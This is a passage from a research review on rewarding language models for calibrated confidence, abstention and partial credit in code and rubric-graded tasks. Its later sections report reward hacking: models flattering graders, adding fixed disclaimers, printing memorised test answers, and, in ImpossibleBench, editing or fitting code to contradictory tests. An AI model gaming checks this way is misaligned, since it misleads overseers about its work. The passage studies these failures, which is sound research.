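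The published figures allow a rough version of this test. Wei et al. and Gao et al. both included R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before training. Both groups trained Llama on factual questions and tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The last column shows the drop in right answers as a share of the drop in all answers, which assumes that training replaced some answers with "I don't know" and left the rest unchanged.

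| Training | Test set | Right among original answers | Right among answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | GSM8K | 84% | 89% |
| R-Tuning | ARC-Challenge | 82% | 82% |
| Fixed abstention reward | ARC-Challenge | 82% | 55% |
| Fixed abstention reward | BIG-Bench Hard | 66% | 42% |
| Fixed abstention reward | BioASQ | 56% | 30% |

The R-Tuning models abstained on 91% of GSM8K questions and 88% of ARC-Challenge questions, with no sign that they were picking out the ones they would have got wrong. The models trained with an abstention reward did abstain more selectively, but they were still too cautious on ARC-Challenge. The reward favored abstaining only when the chance of being right was below 50%, yet more than half of the answers they withheld would have been right.

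### Side effects

The table lists the clearest examples of each side effect. The abstention by topic comes from supervised training, not from an abstention reward.

| Side effect | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost correct answers | Wei and colleagues, Qwen from memory | 18.6% right, compared with 28.6% for outcome-only training |
| Lost correct answers | Gao and colleagues, two-stage method, Llama | 42.7% right, compared with 56.3% for outcome-only training |
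| Collapse | Jha and colleagues, Granite, 0.3 for abstaining | Abstained on every question |
| Collapse | Che and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B, penalty of 4.5 | Almost stopped answering questions that it still got right at least 94% of the time |
| Insensitivity to stakes | Wu and colleagues, threshold stated in the prompt | Abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold |
| Insensitivity to stakes | He and colleagues, SimpleQA-Verified | Accuracy 38 points below the stated threshold on average |
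| Abstaining by topic | Wei and colleagues, R-Tuning, GSM8K | Abstained on 91% of problems, of which the untrained model had solved 83% |

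## Training experiments that reward accurate confidence

A model that abstains gives the user no answer, even when its best guess would have been useful. A reward that scores confidence lets the model answer every question and give a probability that each answer is right. Damani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with this kind of reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained.

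One experiment used GRPO to train a language model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with eight paragraphs. These included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence.

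A second copy of the model was trained with a reward based only on the outcome, and it never stated its confidence during training. To get a confidence score at test time, the researchers added the start of a sentence about confidence to the model's output and let it fill in the number.

### Calibration on the training task and elsewhere

The HotpotQA test questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them. The other six test sets covered trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and mathematics.

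| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Outcome-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Confidence-scoring | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Outcome-only training raised the model's estimated average confidence from about 93% to about 100%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets. This estimate adds accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which gives average confidence if the model is overconfident throughout. Calibration appeared to improve on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed, so the higher confidence increased ECE.

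The confidence-scored model was about one point less accurate than the outcome-only model on HotpotQA and slightly more accurate elsewhere. It used most of the confidence scale, while the outcome-only model gave almost every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. On unfamiliar tasks, the confidence-scored model's confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 points on average (an ECE of 0.21).

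Averages over several test sets can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, all the trained models were right about 90% of the time, so the outcome-only model, whose stated confidence was usually near 100%, looked well calibrated.

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment on two other models. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 after confidence-scored training and 0.38 after outcome-only training. With Qwen3-8B the gap was smaller, 0.23 against 0.36. Outcome-only training barely changed either model's calibration on other tasks, with ECE staying at 0.48 for OLMo and going from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3. The harm outside the training task therefore appeared mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. The benefit of the confidence-scoring reward appeared in all three models.

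The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the outcome-only model to write such an analysis at test time lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the confidence-scored model to leave the analysis out raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. It also shortened the model's replies from 249 tokens to 113, not far above the outcome-only model's 92.

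For comparison, they also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At test time they told this model never to abstain and asked for its confidence, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31. An abstention reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below a threshold, which is much less information than a percentage.

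### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost without error. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across three mathematics test sets was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after outcome-only training and 0.10 after confidence-scored training. Accuracy was about 73% with either reward.

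However, the model's analyses of its own uncertainty were generic and seldom mentioned a particular step of the solution. The researchers therefore tried a supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-R1 critique each of the untrained model's solutions to 500 problems, then trained the model on the results.

| Training on mathematics | Accuracy on five other sets | ECE | AUROC |
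|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Confidence-scoring | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Warm-up, then confidence-scoring | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| The same, with one extra line in the prompt | 49.8% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The warm-up gave the best calibration but lowered accuracy on other tasks by seven points, to below the model's accuracy before training. When Damani and colleagues read the model's replies, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. They had first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget things. Adding a line to the prompt that warned the model not to put numbers in that field when the question had nothing to do with mathematics recovered six of the seven points, but also removed about half of the advantage in calibration.

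### Whether the information is still there

If an outcome-only model says "100%" about everything, it may have lost track of which answers are doubtful, or it may only have stopped saying so. Damani and colleagues tried several ways of getting a better confidence estimate for the outcome-only model's HotpotQA answers:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
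| Average probability of the words in the answer | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| A second 7B model trained to predict correctness | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| A linear probe of the model's last layer | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Further training of the analysis and confidence only | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The second model read the question and the outcome-only model's solution, and predicted fairly well whether the solution was correct. This means the solutions contain clues that a capable model can use. It doesn't prove that the outcome-only model could use them, because a 7-billion-parameter model may also judge the answers from its own knowledge.

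A linear probe is a much simpler tool that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer of the model. Its Brier score was no better than the roughly 0.23 obtained by giving every answer the same 63% confidence, although its ECE of 0.10 looks respectable. The probe might have failed because the information was gone, or because the last layer doesn't hold it in a form that a weighted sum can read. On mathematics, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.65.

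The best evidence that the model retained some information about its uncertainty after training is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, nearly all of these probabilities were too high, so their ECE was poor, but they ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the confidence-scored model's statements did. Training therefore seems to have suppressed the model's stated uncertainty on HotpotQA more than its underlying uncertainty. On mathematics, word probabilities barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52.

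For the last row of the table, the researchers started with the outcome-only model and used the Brier term to train only its analysis and confidence. The model learned to state a confidence close to its average accuracy, which barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that outcome-only training leaves too little variety in a model's outputs for later training to be effective.

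### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Training only the confidence works much better on a model that has not been through outcome-only training. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model first wrote an answer, which they then treated as part of the question. In a separate step, the model gave a confidence from 0 to 10, and they rewarded only this number.

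The reward used the logarithmic scoring rule, with limits to keep the penalty finite. In this setup, the reward couldn't teach the model to answer incorrectly on purpose, because the answer was already fixed when the reward was applied.

| Test set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
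| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. The model's ranking of answers improved on the other two sets, which it had not been trained on, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA did not improve. Four other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, also improved on TriviaQA, though two Qwen models still had an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe on the internal state of the same Llama model. It reached an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, so the model had usable information about its own errors before the confidence training, even though its stated confidence reflected little of it. The probe transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55 on MedQA and 0.54 on CommonsenseQA, while training the model to state its confidence generalized better.

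Because this method doesn't reward the answers themselves, the model doesn't get better at answering. A developer who wants both accurate confidence and better answers has to combine this training with a reward for correctness, and then the details of the algorithm begin to matter.

### How GRPO's division distorts probabilities

Damani and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec show how keeping it can affect training. They trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events and rewarded them with the log rule.

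The simplest test used 10,000 made-up questions in 20 categories, each with a fixed rate of "yes" answers. The model was a table of adjustable numbers that only had to learn the 20 rates. After training with standard GRPO, it predicted 99%, the highest available probability, for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, it learned the rates almost exactly.

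They repeated the comparison using Qwen3-4B and data from real experiments in which biologists had disabled a gene in human cells. The model had to predict whether disabling the gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

| Algorithm | Made-up questions: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
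| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy barely varied within each type of question, at 75% for the made-up questions and 67% or 68% for the genes. An answer counts as accurate if the model's probability is on the right side of 50%, so a trainer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

A small example shows the cause. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the attempts in a group say 70% while the other half say 90%. The log rule gives these rewards:

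| Result | Reward for saying 70% | Reward for saying 90% | Advantage of 90% after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happens (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −1 |

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the log rule, saying 90% instead of 70% gains 0.25 when the event happens and loses 1.10 when it doesn't. The average loss is about 0.15, so the rule favours the honest answer. But in a group with two equally common rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation turns every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. Saying 90% then has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Because the large penalty for a confident error now counts only as much as the small gain for a confident success, training pushes the stated probability upward. When the event's actual probability is below 50%, the same effect pushes the stated probability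 toward zero.

This effect is not exactly the same in question answering. An event has one result for the whole group, but attempts at a question may include both right and wrong answers, which changes the spread of the rewards. The two cases match when every attempt gives the same answer.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They prove that with large groups of attempts, the division pushes a model toward altered probabilities. Each outcome's true probability is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards the attempts would receive if that outcome occurred, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

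Suppose three outcomes have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the rewards vary half as much under the most likely outcome as under the other two, training pushes the model toward 67%, 20% and 13%, which is overconfident. If they vary twice as much under the most likely outcome, training pushes it toward 33%, 40% and 27%, which is flatter and wrongly ranks the second outcome first. In theory, the distortion can produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

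In practice, Ye and colleagues saw only overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search for news and forecast events. They tested a Brier reward and a log reward, each with and without the division. Under both rewards, the division made the Brier and log scores progressively worse, while the share of events for which the model ranked the true outcome first stayed about the same.

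Without the division, the full method lowered the Brier score on one forecasting test from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to different models. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained model. Giving a model the articles that the trained model had found improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, rather than from finding better evidence.

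### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Damani and colleagues proved that one reward can serve both accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that the two goals conflict during training and proposes a method, DCPO, that separates them. In each attempt, the words of the reasoning and answer get an advantage based only on correctness, while the words that state the confidence get one based only on how good that confidence is.

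The table compares DCPO with other methods in the paper's Qwen3-8B experiment. The averages cover all five mathematics sets.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, confidence taken from word probabilities | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Outcome-only, confidence stated | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
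| Joint reward of Damani and colleagues | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards (DCPO) | 90.2% | 41.6% | 28.3% | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Accuracy with the joint reward is 3.9 points below the outcome-only model's best, but less than one point below that model's accuracy when it also has to state a confidence. The gap between the joint and separate rewards is 4.3 points in both comparisons. Much of that gap comes from the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, so the nine-point gap on AIME 2024 amounts to about three problems. But the joint reward gave lower accuracy than outcome-only training on all three programming tests, and on all five mathematics sets with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B.

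Other experiments found smaller drops in score. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by less than a point on HotpotQA with the same Qwen3-8B, and by 0.2 points on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by between 0.3 and 1.8 points on the four datasets.

#### What the conflict proof assumes

The proof in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* concerns an overconfident model whose more confident responses are right more often than its less confident ones. Suppose half of a model's responses state 95% confidence and are right 60% of the time, and the other half state 65% confidence and are right 40% of the time. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%. If training makes the more confident responses rarer, average confidence falls, but so does accuracy.

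The proof shows only that the most direct way of lowering average confidence reduces accuracy. A model that states its confidence separately can learn to lower it without reducing accuracy, by keeping its answer and writing a smaller number after it.

The proof also treats accuracy, the target that confidence should match, as fixed. An overconfident model can also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by becoming more accurate. The reward used by Damani and colleagues encourages this because it scores each answer separately. At 95% confidence, its Brier term subtracts 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one. For a model that claims near certainty about everything, the Brier term therefore favours right answers, as does the other part of the reward.

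The two results are compatible. The theorem describes the best behaviour under a reward, while the proof describes one direction of change at a point where the model is still overconfident. Two reward terms can conflict during training even if the model eventually reaches the policy that is best for their sum. The disagreement is empirical and concerns how much accuracy the model loses before it reaches that policy.

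#### Why hard problems might suffer

The joint reward may do worse on hard problems because it reinforces the occasional correct solution less when the model is rightly doubtful. At a stated confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, which is 1.9 points at 95% confidence and 0.4 points at 20%. An outcome-only reward always gives a difference of 1. This explanation would fit the table, where the joint reward matched outcome-only training on the easier MATH-500 but fell behind on the AIME.

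GRPO's division may offer another explanation. It would cancel the weakness just described when all attempts in a group state the same confidence, but it would also distort the confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* describes GRPO with the division and reports that the joint reward drove stated confidence toward extreme values. Damani and colleagues left the division out and saw confidences spread over the whole range. If the comparison kept the division for the joint reward, it tested a weaker version of Damani and colleagues' method.

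#### The confidence reward in DCPO

DCPO's reward for confidence is open to criticism. It penalizes the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the attempt's result (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and its group's accuracy. If a quarter of the attempts in a group are right, the target is 62.5% for the right ones and 12.5% for the wrong ones.

A model that can't tell whether its attempt is right does best by stating 12.5% when its true chance of being right is 25%, and 80% when its true chance is 60%. The rule thus encourages models to understate low chances and overstate high ones, and Tan and colleagues note that it isn't a proper scoring rule. Using the group's accuracy alone as the target would remove most of this incentive, but in the experiments it raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, perhaps because a model can't learn to distinguish its right attempts from its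 wrong ones when the whole group shares one target.

Separating the rewards still seems useful. When the researchers applied DCPO's two rewards together to the whole response, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. A proper rule such as the Brier score would also work with this separation. It couldn't directly reward a model for answering badly, because its reward would never apply to the words of the answer.

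### Small models compared with large ones

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with the two rewards they derived by averaging over thresholds: the one that matches Damani and colleagues' reward, and the log rule with capped penalties.

They measured how much a user would gain by discarding answers below a confidence threshold. For each threshold they counted the right and wrong answers that remained. They averaged these counts over all thresholds, then compared the ratio of right to wrong with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for their small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, discarding doubtful answers multiplied the ratio by about 2.2 for the small model and about 1.2 for GPT-5.

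The measure compares each model with itself, so the result doesn't mean that the small model gave more right answers or fewer wrong ones than GPT-5. The small model had also trained on mathematics with a reward closely related to the measure.

On SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was about the same as that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. Training on mathematics had taught it to state lower confidence in its factual answers, at least to some extent. But a model that is nearly always wrong can get a low calibration error by stating low confidence every time, so this result is weak evidence that the model could distinguish its few correct answers from its wrong ones.

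Wu and colleagues also tested a confidence estimate that needs no special reward. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict reward by reducing its squared error. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's prediction at the end of an answer is in effect an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Wu and colleagues found this estimate to be a strong baseline. A developer could show it to users, but the model's own answers would still not express doubt.

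### Several answers with a probability for each

A single confidence score shows how doubtful an answer is, but not which other answers might be right. Someone asking about the bridge might prefer "1871, 20%; 1874, 15%; 1868, 10%". Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers, each with its own probability.

The reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between each answer's probability and its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Because the gaps are averaged over three answers while each right answer earns a full point, the calibration term has a third of the weight it has in the single-answer reward. That is well below the weight at which a model could increase its reward by answering wrong on purpose. When a question has only one right answer, a format reward also requires the three probabilities to add up to no more than 100%.

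Damani and colleagues found that single-answer training doesn't reliably stop a model from giving high confidence to answers that can't all be true. They sampled many answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each different answer. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but went above 100% on unfamiliar datasets.

In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, a patient has a fever, is coughing blood and is underweight. The model compares three diagnoses in its reasoning and gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. For comparison, the researchers sampled three separate answers from a model trained with the single-answer reward. The table shows the total number of tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) across all three answers. "First answer" is the accuracy of the first answer in the list or, for the comparison model, of one of the three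 samples chosen at random.

| Test | Training | Score for right answers in the set | First answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| Medical diagnosis | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA, with paragraphs missing | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA, with paragraphs missing | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
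| Programming | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

Models trained to give three answers did about equally well whether or not they were also trained to state probabilities. Their sets of answers contained more right answers on every test than three separate attempts did, and took less than half as much text because the model reasoned only once.

The exception is the first answer in medical diagnosis, which was right 12 points less often. The reward counts a right answer equally anywhere in the list, so it gives the model no reason to put its best diagnosis first. The three-answer model would be more useful to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to test for, but less useful to one who reads only the first answer.

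## Partial credit: passed tests, checklist points and the option to report failure

Many answers are partly right. A program can work on some inputs and fail on others, and a medical answer can name the right drug but the wrong dose. Partial credit rewards the part that is right. Trainers commonly base it on either the share of unit tests a program passes or the share of points a grading model awards from a written checklist.

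Suppose a trainer asks a model to write a program that finds the shortest route between two towns. The trainer has ten tests, six with small maps and four with large ones. The model's program tries every route, which works on small maps but takes too long on large ones.

| Reply | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| The slow program, presented as finished | 0 | 0.6 |
| The slow program, with a warning about large maps | 0 | 0.6 |
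| "I couldn't solve this", with no program | 0 | 0 |

A slow program with a warning would be more useful than a bare admission of failure, but neither rule rewards the warning, because the check only runs the code. The rules differ in how they affect the admission. Suppose seven of eight attempts are the slow program and one is "I couldn't solve this". With all-or-nothing scoring, all eight get 0 and give GRPO no training signal. With partial credit, each slow program has an advantage of +0.38 and the admission has −2.65. Partial credit therefore adds pressure against admitting failure on tasks the model never completes, where all-or-nothing scoring has no direct effect.

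### Why some teams pay only for passing every test

In 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepCoder-14B, an open programming model trained on 24,000 problems. It earned a reward only when its program passed every sampled test within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this rule was meant to stop the model from printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the main problem. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B* adds that the team avoided partial rewards because they could lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes a similar rule that gives 1 for passing every test and −1 for a wrong answer.

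If three of ten tests are public examples, a program that only prints their answers earns 0.3 with partial credit and 0 with all-or-nothing scoring. However, all-or-nothing scoring still gives full credit to a program that passes all ten tests by exploiting flaws in them.

### Experiments with the two test rewards

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with each rule and kept the other settings the same. They used GRPO and, for one model, also RLOO, a related algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. Each cell below gives the percentage for all-or-nothing scoring, then the percentage for partial credit.

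| Model and algorithm | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

With GRPO, partial credit helped the DeepSeek model learn faster only at first. By the end, the versions trained with and without partial credit had solved almost the same training problems. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was about two percentage points lower with partial credit in all four comparisons.

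To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no attempt in the group had passed every test. Partial credit should help most on these problems, since an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. Yet one update with partial credit barely changed the probability the model assigned to a known correct program. They then had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into near misses, which needed only a small fix, and dead ends, such as programs with the wrong algorithm. On 57% of the problems, the update reinforced at least one dead end and discouraged at least one near miss.

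One task is to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. With partial credit for passed tests, it could receive a higher reward than a program that was closer to the efficient solution but had a logical error. The share of tests passed is therefore also a poor basis for telling a user how close a program is to working.

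In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs pass it. On 53% of the problems in one collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy for Qwen3-8B before training. If every test counts equally, passing one more easy test earns as much as passing the first hard one. Wang and colleagues gave less weight to tests the model usually passes and to tests with many others of similar difficulty. Their model had up to four tries at each problem and saw the test results after each try.

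| Reward | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.6% | 29.4% |
| Reweighted share | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Reweighted share plus a reward for passing every test | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Partial credit accounts for only part of the gain on Codeforces. The full method also favours solutions that need fewer tries, and the model still reached 34.7% without partial credit. So partial credit can help a model write better programs if the trainer weights the tests well. Both experiments measured only how many problems the models solved, not whether they admitted that a program was unfinished.

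### Checklists for open-ended answers

No program can run a medical answer against test cases. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, instead had a language model write a checklist for each question, usually from a reference answer. A grading model decides which points a response satisfies, and the reward is

reward = weight of the satisfied points ÷ weight of all the points

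One question describes a man with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose a model calculates the 780 correctly and recommends giving it all. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each type of point, its score would be:

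| Checklist point | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Half of it |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes |
| Interprets the severity of the acidity | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No |

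A strict grader would give this answer 1.7 of 5.3 points, or 0.32. A lenient grader that accepted the half-satisfied checklist point would give it 0.45, although the dose is five times too high. Adding that the model was unsure how fast to give the drug would earn nothing more, because no checklist point covers this.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the grader rated each training response from 1 to 10 with no checklist or reference answer. It scored 31.7% when the grader could see the reference answer, 35.9% when the grader had a checklist based on the reference answer, and 32.0% when the checklist was written without the reference answer. With either checklist, the grader read the points and gave one overall rating instead of adding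 up the points' weights.

GPT-4o-mini graded the responses both in training and in the main HealthBench tests, so some of the gain could come from learning what that grader scores highly. But scores also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where this explanation doesn't apply. The experiments didn't measure whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### How models game a checklist

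*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained against weak graders greatly improved their checklist scores from those graders, but that the gains did not carry over when a panel of three stronger models did the grading. The weak graders gave credit for compound points that a response satisfied only in part, as in the bicarbonate example. They also credited statements that a response only implied and passages that were merely on the right topic.

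A stronger grader helps, but the checklist may still reward the wrong things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a grader with a checklist preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. About 90% of the checklist weight was for including particular statements, so the trained model wrote longer responses with more claims. It did worse on the checklist points about leaving things out.

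Some checklist points rewarded advice to consult a healthcare provider, and a model can earn them by adding the same disclaimer to every response. Because the disclaimer never varies, it doesn't help readers identify doubtful answers, even though it may sound like an admission of uncertainty. A model that always states 60% confidence has the same problem.

Graders can also favour overstatement. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length among the typical ways of gaming rubric-based rewards. A grader that gives more credit for self-praise would directly reward unjustified confidence, which an outcome-only check does not do.

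To detect such gaming, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training grader and with a stronger model from a different family. If the gap between their scores grows during training, that suggests gaming, because a constant bias in either grader would leave the gap unchanged. These studies measured disagreement between graders, and none of the results above shows whether training changed how much uncertainty the models expressed.

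### Tasks that cannot be passed honestly

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what released models do when the only honest result is failure. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, either by altering one expected result or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. A program that follows the instructions must fail at least one test. The models were told to follow the instructions, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. Passing every test therefore counts as cheating, whether the model changed the tests or wrote code to fit them.

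On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the versions with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It cheated far less often on self-contained programming puzzles, where the rate was 2.9% for versions with one altered result.

In the main experiment, a model that noticed the contradiction still had to complete a fixed number of turns and received the failed test results. Zhong and colleagues then let models end the task at once by flagging it for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly.

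The wording of the prompt also affected how often models cheated. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop and explain any flaw. Much of the cheating therefore depended on how the models understood the task and whether they could complete it by reporting a problem.

*ImpossibleBench* measures cheating, and its flag comes close to measuring willingness to admit failure, but the models did not state any confidence. It also does not show which training rewards caused the behaviour. If a trainer used such tasks with one wrong test out of ten, a correct program would earn 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.9 under partial credit, while a cheating program would earn 1 under both. Partial credit would therefore cut the gain from cheating from 1 to 0.1. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation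 of the rewards in each group, which cancels this reduction in any group that contains only these two kinds of program.

Flagging the task would earn 0 under both rules unless the trainer assigned it a score, as an abstention reward does. Another approach, used in *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), is to add training examples with deliberately wrong tests to reduce this kind of gaming by models that revise their programs after seeing test results.

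### A grading model that knows how sure it is

Where no exact check exists, the reward depends on the grader's calibration, and grading models are often overconfident. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a reward from a 26-billion-parameter grading model that reads a problem and a response and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They asked the grader each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, because graders tend to favour one position. They then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept the adjustment fixed during training.

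They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The ordinary grader in the table uses the same underlying model and the same two corrections, but it gets its probabilities from the model's next-word predictions instead of a component trained to make decisions.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
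| Ordinary grader | 75.5% |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

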